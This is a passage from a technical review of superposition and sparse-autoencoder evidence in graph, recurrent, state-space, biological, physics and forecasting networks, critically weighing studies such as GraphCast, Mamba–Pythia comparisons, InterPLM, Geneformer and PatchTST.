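which is the mean at p = 1 and approaches the maximum as p grows. They measured alignment by taking the largest coordinate of each direction, ignoring its sign, and dividing it by the direction's length. A direction along one axis scores 1. The researchers give 1/√d as the score of a random direction in d dimensions, but that is the lowest possible score. In 16 dimensions it is 0.25, while a random direction typically scores about 0.5.

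Alignment rose with p on the chains in both a narrow layer (width 10) and a wide one (width 22). Changing the final pooling mainly affected the graph-level directions. Using the same function to combine neighbours in the last message-passing layer aligned directions at both levels and reduced the number of node-level features per axis. In the narrow layer, alignment sometimes fell again above p = 2, where training was less stable.

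The study gives two reasons why training moves in this direction. The first is that the gradient for each node is proportional to xᵖ⁻¹. If two nodes have values 1 and 3 in a channel, they get equal updates at p = 1, but at p = 4 the second gets 27 times as much. Large coordinates therefore keep growing at the expense of small ones. The second reason is that a feature spread over many channels has a small value in each, which a noisy node can easily exceed under max pooling. In a simulation with 2 to 20 dimensions, vectors along one axis lost less information to such noise than randomly oriented ones.

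These results confirm that pooling can create a privileged basis in a graph network. They have little relevance to graph-level superposition, where the number of features per axis barely changed with p.

### Runs that leave dimensions unused

Some networks never use much of their last layer. The researchers measured this by counting the singular values of the pooled vectors that were at least a ten-thousandth of the largest. In some runs on the chains, the count rose to the full width of 16, but in others it stayed lower, sometimes far below the number of classes the network had learned. They call a run collapsed if the count is below that number. Some class directions must then overlap, however wide the layer is. This overlap comes from training rather than a lack of space, as it does in neurons that become polysemantic by accident.

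The final ReLU is one cause of lost dimensions, because it sets any channel that is negative for every graph to zero. A leaky ReLU, which lets a small fraction of each negative value through, made this much rarer.

The training loss can also keep a network from using an extra dimension. The loss is lower when class directions point away from each other, because evidence for one class then counts against the others. Three unit-length class directions can do this in a plane, at 120° to one another, with inner products of −0.5. If one of them tilts into a third dimension, with a component of 0.6 there, its inner products with the other two rise to −0.4. The loss goes up at first, even though the extra dimension might eventually help. Training may therefore stay in the plane until the benefit outweighs this increase.

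In d dimensions, at most d + 1 directions can all be more than 90° apart, and any set of more than 2d directions must include a pair less than 90° apart. With enough classes, the obstacle disappears and the network tends to use its full width.

Collapse was more common in GIN than in GCN. It was also more common in narrower layers and when there were more classes to learn. The patterns for width and number of classes partly follow from the definition, since a layer with fewer dimensions than learned classes always counts as collapsed.

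### Dictionaries for weather and fluid flow

Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on graph networks that predict real or simulated physics. The largest example is GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind that passes messages over a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the eighth of GraphCast's 16 message-passing layers. The layer has width 512, and their main SAE had 4,096 latents, with 32 active at each node.

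Single latents and single neurons were compared with labelled maps of extreme weather using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most cases and raises few false alarms. For tropical cyclones, the best latent scored 0.48 and the best neuron 0.01. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, the best neuron scored 0.30. For blocking, a pattern in which weather systems stall, the best score was only 0.1.

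Individual neurons in GraphCast detect cyclones poorly, but this is weak evidence of superposition. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, as in a transformer's residual stream, so there is no particular reason for a feature to line up with a single coordinate. A probe that combined all 512 coordinates would be a fairer comparison. Larger dictionaries did worse on cyclones, perhaps because they split cyclones into separate features by region.

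Two latents followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. The model may infer it, but the latents could instead be following something else that varies with the seasons. An SAE trained on a copy of GraphCast with random weights also found daily and seasonal cycles, though its strongest latents mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

Some latents in the trained model responded to the mesh instead of the weather. GraphCast builds its mesh by repeatedly subdividing a 20-sided solid, and nodes from the early stages have additional long-range connections. These latents may reflect real features of the network, but they don't belong in a count of weather concepts.

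MacMillan and Ouellette also tested the cyclone latent by changing it while GraphCast forecast Hurricane Ida. They multiplied it by a fixed factor at every step for ten days and left the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Higher factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure, and the storm kept roughly the same path. Winds and pressures stayed in physical balance under moderate changes, but a factor of 1.5 produced an unrealistic runaway storm. The network therefore responds sensibly to this direction, though one working direction doesn't show how many features are packed into the layer.

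The evidence from fluid models is weaker. Hu and Liu (2025), in *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on MeshGraphNet, a network of width 128 that predicts the flow around a cylinder. They used the most variable latents to select mesh points and checked whether the points lay in the strongest vortices. The F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.49 for principal components. But choosing the points with the longest activation vectors, without a dictionary, scored 0.55.

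Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, then used the SAE to shift the timing of the predicted vortices by eight frames, about a third of a cycle. They looked for pairs of latents that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart and rotated each pair, which moves the oscillation forward without changing its size. This removed 26.1% of the squared error, compared with 16.0% when they applied the same procedure to principal components and 4.1% with the raw coordinates. Scaling single latents or fixing them at a constant value made the predictions much worse, because the oscillation depends on two latents changing together.

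The test covered only one flow and one shift, and the researchers chose their settings on the same run they used for the results. The code was also hardly sparse, with about 127 of the 1,024 latents (12.4%) active at once, almost as many as the layer's 128 dimensions. Sparse coding is not guaranteed to find the right features under those conditions.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes an autoencoder for SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that designs drug-like molecules. The autoencoder compresses 256 dimensions to 128 latents to look for chemical properties such as polarity. Because it has fewer latents than dimensions, it isn't designed to find features in superposition.

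Pertl and colleagues did not train a dictionary or intervene on their networks, though they knew which concepts the networks needed. The physics studies had dictionaries but no list of the true features. An SAE trained on the cycle networks could show whether they have separate features for triangles and squares or one for both. Removing each feature's direction in turn would then show which labels depend on it.

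## What has been found in recurrent and state-space networks?

Small recurrent networks trained on a memory task overlay inputs that arrived at different times in their state, the activation vector they update at every step. There is much less evidence from larger recurrent models, partly because most dictionaries for them are trained on the vectors passed between layers rather than on the state.

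### Why memory takes up width

In the simplest recurrent network, the state at time t is

hₜ = w₀xₜ + W hₜ₋₁,

where xₜ is the current input and W is a matrix of learned weights. Every step multiplies the old state by W, so an input that arrived s steps ago now lies along the direction wₛ = Wˢw₀. Recalling d features after k steps means keeping k + 1 ages of each one apart, or d(k + 1) feature-age pairs. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, introduced the term temporal superposition for the overlap between these pairs when the state has too few dimensions for them.

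The link between memory and width was known before this term was introduced. White calculated in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* that the memory capacity of linear recurrent networks grows with their size. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) covers how accurately a recurrent network can retrieve a sequence of tokens stored as a sum of random vectors. Sharma and colleagues used directions learned during training instead of random ones.

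### The delayed-recall task

Sharma and colleagues trained networks to output, at every step, the input from k steps earlier. Each input was nonzero with probability p, and nonzero values were random numbers between 0 and 1. With k = 0, this is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Most of the networks had one input feature and a two-dimensional state, so any overlap came only from storing inputs from different steps.

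One paper compared three designs. The first is linear throughout. The second has the same linear state but applies a ReLU to the output. The paper calls this second design a state-space model, though it is far simpler than the language models of that name. The third applies a ReLU to the output and also to the state at every step.

For the linear network, the expected error splits into four parts. Let aₛ be the inner product of wₛ with the readout direction; this is how an input of age s affects the output. Let μ be the mean of a nonzero input and ν its mean square.

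| Part of the loss | Formula | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| task error | pν(aₖ − 1)² | favours reading the due input at full strength |
| projection interference | pν Σ aₛ² | penalizes reading inputs of any other age |
| composition interference | p²μ² Σ aₛaᵣ | penalizes effects that add up when several inputs are active |
| mean correction | −2p²μ² Σ aₛ | favours leakage that raises the output towards the average input |

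The sum for composition interference runs over all pairs of different ages, and the other two sums run over every age except k. The last two parts depend on p², so they matter only when inputs are frequent. If every input is active, pν is 0.33 and p²μ² is 0.25, but at 99% sparsity they fall to 0.0033 and 0.000025.

The linear network learns a spiral in which each step rotates an input's direction and shrinks its magnitude, so old inputs fade gradually. Sharma and colleagues proved that the state must shrink this way, because otherwise the error from old inputs would grow without limit on long sequences.

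### Hiding memories behind a ReLU

A ReLU on the output makes half of the state space free of interference. When inputs are sparse enough that only one is active at a time, the penalty for projection interference becomes pν Σ ReLU(aₛ)². A memory with a negative aₛ adds no penalty because the ReLU removes its effect on the output. The ideal strategy is to keep each memory where its projection onto the readout direction is negative until it is due to be output.

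For a delay of three steps at 99% sparsity, the best network with a linear state and a ReLU output rotated its memories by almost exactly 90° per step and shrank them by a factor of 0.43. If it reads the due input at full strength, an input of value 1 has these effects:

| Age of the input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect before the ReLU | 0 | −5.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.03 |
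| Output if no other input is active | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

The network recalls the input on time and outputs almost nothing from it at other ages. But the strategy fails if another input of similar size arrived two steps after the one now due, because that later input, now at age 1, has an effect of −5.4 that cancels the correct output. This fits the researchers' suspicion that networks avoid the strategy on dense data because active memories would cancel the output.

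The geometry changes sharply with sparsity. On fully dense inputs, the best networks rotated a memory by a total of 79° to 94° between its arrival and its recall, for delays of two to seven steps. On sparse inputs, the total was usually near 270°, which takes the memory through the whole interference-free half of the plane. For a seven-step delay, the total rotation was 107° at 70% sparsity and 265° at 90%.

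A linear state cannot use the free half perfectly at longer delays. If an input rotates 270° over a delay of five steps, it moves 54° per step. Inputs of at least three consecutive ages therefore lie on the side facing the readout, but only one of them is due to be read out.

With a ReLU in the recurrence as well, the network isn't restricted to a spiral. On sparse inputs, the best of these networks kept all waiting memories in the free half and only the one due for recall outside it. They could also forget an input at once by making its contribution to the state negative, which the ReLU sets to zero at the next step. The memories often gathered where both neurons are positive, as expected if the ReLU makes the neuron axes a privileged basis. Inputs have fixed directions in these networks only when one input is active at a time.

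### Fewer features, remembered for longer

Sharma and colleagues studied how memory competes with the number of features by giving fully nonlinear networks five input features of slightly different importance while keeping the state at two dimensions.

| Delay | Feature-age pairs in the full task | Features kept | Feature-age pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
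| 3 | 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | 1 | 6 |

At delay 0, the features form the familiar pentagon. At longer delays, the network keeps fewer features but holds each one for the full delay, because a feature that fades before it is needed does not reduce the loss. The state holds four to six directions at every delay, so storing a feature for longer seems to use the same limited capacity as storing more features.

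These directions also fit the definition of superposition. If the inputs stopped and the network kept running, it would output the stored values one after another. This single readout recovers values of every age from one state, as long as the inputs are sparse enough.

Larger networks give mixed support. With ten features and a delay of two, a ten-dimensional state held all 30 pairs with almost no interference. The researchers also trained 1,000 networks with 100 dimensions to remember 75 features for two steps, which requires 225 pairs. In all of them, the average effect of the waiting memories on the outputs was negative, as predicted. But the average effect of a due input on its own output stayed below 0.1, and perfect recall requires 1. These networks therefore kept few of the features or recalled them very faintly.

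Even in two dimensions, many networks did not learn the expected geometry. Across delays of two to seven steps and sparsities of 90% to 99%, the geometry appeared in 11–31% of linear networks, 21–54% of those with only a ReLU output and 8–31% of fully nonlinear ones. Some of the ReLU-output figures are probably too low, because the criteria for those networks required a shrinkage factor above 0.5. That would exclude the network in the three-step example, which was the best of the 100 trained on that task.

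The theory also assumes that each input is independent of the ones before it, which is not true of words in a text. When the researchers varied the delay at random instead of fixing it, and signalled when to begin recall, many networks arranged a feature's ages along a shrinking line rather than a spiral. With a linear state, a ReLU output and very sparse inputs, the pentagon of five features returned. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

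### Do Mamba and transformers have the same features?

Mamba is a language model that uses a recurrent state in place of attention. It is a selective state-space model: its state changes linearly, but the current token determines how much to keep and how much to add. Each layer multiplies what it reads from the state by a gate, then adds the result to a residual stream like a transformer's. Mamba does not apply a ReLU to remove negative values from the reading, so the free half-space of the toy networks does not carry over directly. Instead, a gate could keep stored memories out of the layer's output by staying closed until they are needed.

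Shi and colleagues found no study of superposition at scale in a selective state-space language model as of September 2026. Several groups have trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on such models, but this doesn't amount to such a study, because the researcher chooses how many latents an SAE learns.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba-130M with Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text. They trained a separate SAE with 24,576 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream after each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over a million tokens.

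| Comparison with Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| latents from Mamba | 0.74 |
| latents from a second Pythia, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| latents from new SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |

Wang and colleagues found that more than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Changing the architecture made little more difference than retraining the transformer. This comparison slightly favours Mamba because it has twice as many layers, which gave twice as many candidates for each match. When they compared single neurons instead of latents, they found almost no similarity. They repeated the study on RWKV, another recurrent language model, and found slightly lower correlations.

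Thirty percent of 24,576 latents is over 7,000 matches per layer, almost ten times the width, but this number may overstate how many features the models represent. The near-perfect matches were mostly latents for single tokens, such as a particular punctuation mark or word ending. Both models receive the same tokens, so such latents could match even if each model represents tokens as combinations of far fewer properties. Latents for more complex patterns usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

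*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) later reported nearly complete agreement between latents in Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M, but on weaker evidence. The researchers scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They counted a Mamba latent as aligned if its best score exceeded 0.35, and 99.98% did. But no latent scored above 0.41, and the researchers chose the threshold from the observed scores, without a random baseline. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35.

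Nagaraj and colleagues also describe a Mamba latent that responds to slashes in web addresses, hyphens in "K-12" and capital letters in Spanish text. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated features. This is a single case. The Pythia SAE also had almost three times as many latents, so the Mamba SAE may have had too few to separate the features.

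In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disturbed parts of Mamba's activations that vary strongly with the input and tested its recall of facts. On questions about capitals, Mamba's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the answer, rose from 40 to 231. A similar test on a transformer did no such damage. They suggest that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. However, they count 668 of 768 subspaces as sensitive, and disturbing most of a layer would damage recall whether or not its features overlap. Their SAE also compresses 768 dimensions to 230 latents, so it cannot show more features than dimensions.

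### Dictionaries for the state itself

All three groups' SAEs describe a layer's activations at one token. The best attempt to build a dictionary for the recurrent memory is *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), which studied small Qwen3.5 models that use a recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet. In the main experiment, the state of one attention-like head is a 128 × 128 matrix. Each token writes to it by adding kvᵀ, where the vector v holds the content and the vector k, the key, acts as its address. Later tokens retrieve the content with a query that resembles the key.

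At most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another, so a passage of 1,024 tokens must reuse or overlap addresses. The model limits the interference by shrinking the whole state over time and by partly erasing what is already at an address before writing to it. Young's experiments test single writes rather than how much of the overlap remains, which is the natural question for temporal superposition.

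Young trained a dictionary whose entries have the same form as a write to the network's state, then replaced individual writes with these entries. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the replacement changed the output less than deleting the write did. Random entries of the same strength did worse than deletion. The learned entries also beat deletion in 88.1% of cases on Mamba-2, but results were near chance on RWKV-7 and a larger Qwen model. The larger model's dictionary had reconstructed the state more accurately, so good reconstruction did not ensure that the entries could replace writes.

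The dictionary doesn't show superposition either. Only 316 of its 2,048 entries were active, far fewer than the 16,384 numbers in the state. Entries that hardly resembled the writes they replaced performed almost as well as entries that did resemble them (89.0% against 91.4%). Fewer than 1% of entries reappeared when Young retrained the dictionary from another random start.

Wang and colleagues found that when Mamba repeats a pair of tokens it has seen before, it relies on information about the second token that entered the state one position late. The delay comes from a short convolution over neighbouring tokens. Labelling that entry by the token at the position where it was written would therefore name the wrong token.

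### A game player that keeps its plans in separate channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent convolutional network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes easily get stuck, so it helps to plan ahead. The network's state has 96 channels, each with one value per square of the board. Earlier researchers had used linear probes to read the network's plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the plans directly in the channels. They labeled 75 of the 96 channels by hand.

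Many channels represent a direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will later move that way. At least when two boxes are to cross the same square at different times, the network keeps their moves in different channels. It holds the second move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term one after the first box has passed.

Interventions on the channels support their labels. Removing the stored values of 37 randomly chosen plan channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Editing the box-movement channels changed the network's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for probe directions. Editing the channels for the player's own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for probe directions.

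The network also has three to six box-movement channels for each of the four directions, which suggests it had enough space for them. Superposition is still possible in the 29 channels that combine several directions of movement and in the 21 that Taufeeque and colleagues could not label.

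## What has been found in models of biology, physics and time series?

People often judge whether a latent matches a concept by their impressions of the images or texts that activate it. Researchers can check this more independently in models of proteins, genomes, cells and fluids, because databases, laboratory experiments and physical laws describe the same inputs. In several of these models, the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match far more recognizable properties than single coordinates do. There is much less evidence that any layer holds more features than dimensions, and a study of one forecasting model found no sign of it.

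### Proteins and their annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict hidden ones from the rest of the chain. Swiss-Prot, a protein database, records which parts of a protein bind metals, form particular structures or belong to known families.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on all six layers of ESM-2-8M, a small protein language model. They compared single neurons and SAE latents with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts and counted a match if the F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

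The score uses an unusual definition of recall, in which a latent counts as detecting a whole domain (a distinct section of a protein) if it is active anywhere inside it. For example, one latent responds to only two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall is 0.011 under the ordinary definition but 1 under the domain rule.

| | Neurons | SAE latents |
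|---|---|---|
| Units in each layer | 320 | 10,240 |
| Most units matching a concept in any layer | 46 | 2,548 |
| Most concepts matched in any layer | 15 | 143 |

Simon and Zou consider this strong evidence of superposition, but the comparison favours the latents. There are 32 times as many latents as neurons, and the gap is smaller when matching units are measured as a share of the total, where the best results are 25% for latents and 14% for neurons. The "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. The test counts a neuron as on only when its value is high, so it would miss a concept that the neuron represents with strongly negative values.

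The list of 433 concepts was long enough to show more features than dimensions, but the SAEs recovered only 143 of them, which would fit at right angles in 320 dimensions.

The latents reflect what the model learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, though hundreds still matched single types of amino acid. They also tested three latents for glycine, an amino acid that occurs at every third position in collagen. Raising one of these latents at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Changing a latent for glycine in general affected the model's predictions only at that position.

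Some apparent false alarms are gaps in Swiss-Prot's annotations. For example, one latent that responds to a short pattern called a Nudix box was strongly active on a protein not labeled as having one. A second database confirmed that the protein contains the pattern.

SAE latents match more biological concepts in larger protein models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a test with 476 concepts and dictionaries of 20,480 latents. The SAEs captured 233 concepts in ESM2-3B and 72 to 95 in the 8M model. But ESM2-3B's layers have 2,560 dimensions, eight times as many as the small model's, so they have even more room to represent features separately. The number of matches seems to reflect how much a model has learned about proteins, not how tightly it packs its features.

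Biologists can use these dictionaries whether or not the features overlap. Adams, Bai and colleagues (*From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, 2025) used latents to suggest hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a public collection of latent activations for 6.8 billion proteins, from an SAE that expands 2,560 dimensions to 16,384 latents.

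### A latent for viral DNA

Evo 2 is a DNA language model that mostly uses convolutions to combine information along the sequence. Each block adds its output to a running sum, so the coordinates of that sum probably don't form a privileged basis, unlike the channels of InceptionV1.

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 26 of Evo 2. That layer has 4,096 dimensions in the 7-billion-parameter version, according to *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering*. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* links the model's representations to the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, binding sites for proteins that control genes, and prophages (viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome).

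*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, independently tested the prophage latent and found that it responded cleanly to them in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. The latent's average Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for chance, was 0.636. A trained classifier that used Evo 2 scored 0.680. This is a good result for a latent that the SAE learned without labels, but a few clean examples would not have shown how much its performance varies between genomes.

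*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* covers more concepts. Latents were more interpretable than the raw coordinates in 42 of 55 evaluations, and 26 of these had an F1 score above 0.7. Training the SAE on several species and longer stretches of DNA improved its recovery of human features. So if a concept has no latent, the cause may be the SAE's training data rather than the model. As with proteins, a few dozen concepts are too few to show that a layer with thousands of dimensions represents more features than it has dimensions.

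### Which genes belong together, and which control others?

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on measurements of gene activity in about 30 million single cells. Both have a residual stream with one activation vector for each gene in a cell. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models, with 32 latents active at a time. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they were overrepresented in any entry of five biological databases.

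| Model | Layers | Width | Latents per layer | Latents matching a database entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | 18 | 1,152 | 4,608 | 45–59%, depending on the layer |
| scGPT | 12 | 512 | 2,048 | 29–34%, depending on the layer |

One Geneformer latent, for instance, responded most strongly to CDK1, CDC20 and other genes involved in cell division.

Genes that work together also tend to be active in the same cells, so a model could learn these groups without learning which genes control which. Kendiukhov tested this using an experiment in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time in real cells. The test covered 100 of these genes, including 48 that encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If the model had learned which genes a transcription factor controls, turning that factor down should change latents for its known targets.

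Turning down a gene changed at least one latent in 92 of the 100 cases, but only 3 of the 48 transcription factors changed latents associated with their known targets. An SAE trained on cells from more tissues raised that number to 5, but none of the original 3 were among them, so some or all of these successes may be due to chance.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes go together but little about which genes control others. This is plausible, but the test could have missed some of the regulatory information in the model. It used only 20 cells per gene, an average of 2.5 latents responded to each change, and the database of known targets is incomplete. A probe trained on the full activation vectors could show whether the model lacks the information or the SAE lost it.

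In a separate test, Kendiukhov removed 50 Geneformer latents one at a time and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The median effect on genes matching a latent's database label was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. Some of this difference is expected, because a latent gets its label from the genes on which it is most active, and removing it changes the vectors for those genes most. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, but that test had to use placeholder values for gene activity.

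### Do the singular vectors show superposition?

Kendiukhov argues for superposition mainly by comparing the latents in each Geneformer layer with the layer's 50 leading singular vectors, which are essentially principal components. Together, these vectors explain 31–38% of the variance in the activations. Only 189 of 82,525 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with any of them. Kendiukhov describes the other 99.8% as invisible to singular-vector analysis and treats them as confirmation of "massive superposition".

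But singular vectors can miss features that don't overlap at all. Suppose a layer of width 4 holds four features at right angles, all with the same mean and variance. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.4, as do features 3 and 4. The correlation is 0.2 between features 1 and 3 and between 2 and 4, and 0.1 for the remaining two pairs. The singular vectors are then

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½).

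Each has an absolute cosine similarity of exactly 0.5 with every feature direction. All four features would count as invisible under the test, even though each has its own dimension.

Using only 50 singular vectors makes this outcome almost certain. The squares of a vector's cosines with a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the vector can have a cosine above 0.7 with no more than two of them. Fifty singular vectors can therefore match at most 100 perpendicular features. If a Geneformer layer held exactly 1,152 perpendicular features, at least 91% of them would fail the test.

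Kendiukhov also estimates that the model packs more than 70 concepts into each dimension. This figure comes from dividing the total number of latents across all 18 layers by the width of a single layer. Each layer has about four latents per dimension, because Kendiukhov chose dictionaries of that size.

The latents' nearly perpendicular directions, which Kendiukhov calls a signature of superposition, don't establish it either, because random directions in 1,152 dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. The average absolute cosine between random directions is about 0.024, compared with 0.033 to 0.040 between the latents.

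The database matches are better evidence. In Geneformer's first layer, about 2,700 latents matched at least one entry, more than twice the layer's width. The layer would be in superposition if each of these latents represented a property that varied separately, but many may describe nearly the same thing. Two of the layer's cell-division latents have CDK1 among their top genes, and nearly all of its latents fall into six groups whose members tend to be active together.

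A simpler argument for superposition is that scGPT has a vocabulary of about 60,700 genes but only 512 dimensions. However, each gene's vector may combine a much smaller set of shared properties, as with the vocabulary of a language model.

### Can age be separated from illness?

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2026) of three EEG transformers (SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM). The study tested whether editing latents could change one clinical property while preserving others.

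The researchers ranked the latents by how well they aligned with a property such as abnormal brain activity. They then set a growing share of the latents to their average values in a target group, such as normal recordings. Using probes trained on unedited data, they measured how well the target property and other properties could still be read. A selective edit should make the target property harder to read without affecting the others, and should do this better than editing random latents.

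Some properties passed this test, and some showed no sign of being represented. Others were readable but could not be changed separately. For example, suppressing either age or pathology also affected the other.

Overlapping directions could cause this, but so could a correlation in the data, since brain disorders are more common in older people. Toy models merge strongly correlated features when they have too few dimensions to represent them separately. The editing method could also link the two properties. If the people with normal recordings are younger on average, their latent values reflect youth as well as health, and copying those values changes both. Matching the groups by age would help rule this out.

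*Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026) reports that a substantial share of latents in small dictionaries matched several kinds of concept, and that this share fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. This suggests that the small dictionaries merged features the model keeps separate, although larger dictionaries also tend to learn narrower latents regardless of what the model represents.

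In the same study, directions for concepts of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for concepts of different kinds. The directions for deep sleep and slow brain waves had a similarity of 0.90, which makes sense because slow waves are the defining sign of deep sleep.

### A fluid simulator with unfamiliar latents

Walrus is a neural network that simulates fluids and other continuous materials. Shi and colleagues report that Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) examined more than 20,000 latents in one of its layers. They ran Walrus on shear flows, in which neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds. Patterns of active latents recurred across different set-ups, but only some of the time and in parts of the simulation. The latents did not match the standard components into which physicists break a flow.

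The weather model GraphCast gave clearer results than Walrus, with latents that followed tropical cyclones and sea ice. Walrus may represent flows differently from physicists, or the SAE may have divided its features badly. Physicists often choose a decomposition because it is compact or mathematically convenient, so an accurate simulator need not use the same one. Changing individual latents and checking the effect on the simulated flow would help distinguish these explanations.

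### The forecasting model PatchTST

PatchTST is a transformer that forecasts time series, such as hourly electricity use. It cuts the past values into short overlapping patches and treats each one as a token. The original model, described in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), has three layers and a width of 128 by default. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) trained single-layer versions with widths of 16 to 128.

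The eight datasets cover weather, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and the temperature of electrical equipment (four datasets). Yıldırım trained 32 models, one for each dataset and forecast length (96, 192, 336 or 720 steps). The models were about as accurate as the original on weather and electricity, but their squared error was 5–8% higher on traffic and up to 16% higher on one of the temperature datasets.

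Yıldırım then trained SAEs on the neurons of each model's MLP, which has twice as many neurons as the model's width. The dictionaries had half as many latents as neurons, the same number, or four times as many. If the layer overlaid many useful features, the largest dictionary should preserve the forecasts much better than the smallest. To test this, Yıldırım replaced the activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in squared error. A selection of the results shows how much the layer's importance varies:

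| Forecast | MLP removed | Half-size dictionary | Fourfold dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| electricity, 96 steps | +131.4% | +3.28% | +2.89% |
| weather, 96 steps | +55.2% | +0.42% | +0.23% |
| traffic, 336 steps | +12.3% | +2.99% | +1.23% |
| exchange rates, 336 steps | +2.1% | −0.49% | −0.20% |

Across all datasets and forecast lengths, forecasting performance differed by an average of 0.214% between the smallest and largest dictionaries. The largest dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, but this hardly improved the forecasts. More than half of their latents were inactive for the three longer traffic forecasts, compared with at most 7% in all other cases.

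Editing the latents had little effect either. Yıldırım multiplied the ten most active latents in each model by five, which moved the forecasts by an average of 0.031 standard deviations of the series. For electricity forecasts 96 steps ahead, the shift was 0.045, about a fifth of the average forecast error.

### No superposition, an easy task or a poor place to look?

The electricity result is the best evidence against superposition in these layers. Removing the MLP more than doubled the error, so the layer matters, yet a dictionary of 128 latents preserved almost all the benefit of its 256 neurons. A dictionary that small should have done much worse if the forecasts had depended on several hundred overlaid features.

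Many of the other models could not have shown a large difference between dictionaries, because their forecasts depended little on the MLP layer. Removing the whole layer raised the error by a median of about 5.8%, and improved the forecasts in three of the 32 models.

The average error can also hide the loss of rare features, which toy models overlay most readily. If a feature improves electricity forecasts only on public holidays, losing it would barely change the average over a year. Comparing the dictionaries on unusual days would be a more sensitive test.

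The edits provide little evidence about superposition. Even in a layer with one feature per neuron, each feature might have little effect on the output because many features share the influence. A feature that shares its dimensions with others can still have a large effect.

Yıldırım argues that the MLP is an informative place to look for overlap because it is the widest part of the network, where overlap should be weakest. But for the same reason, finding none there does not rule out overlap in the residual stream, which is half as wide and has only 16 dimensions in some models. Linsefors makes a similar distinction for language models.

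Independent results support the explanation that the task is easy. Yıldırım cites DLinear, a one-layer linear model that matches or beats many transformers on these benchmarks, and FITS, which matches PatchTST with only 10,000 to 50,000 parameters. A network has little need to overlay features when the task requires few of them. Yıldırım claims only that competitive forecasting on these benchmarks doesn't require superposition, and suggests that medical or financial data might.

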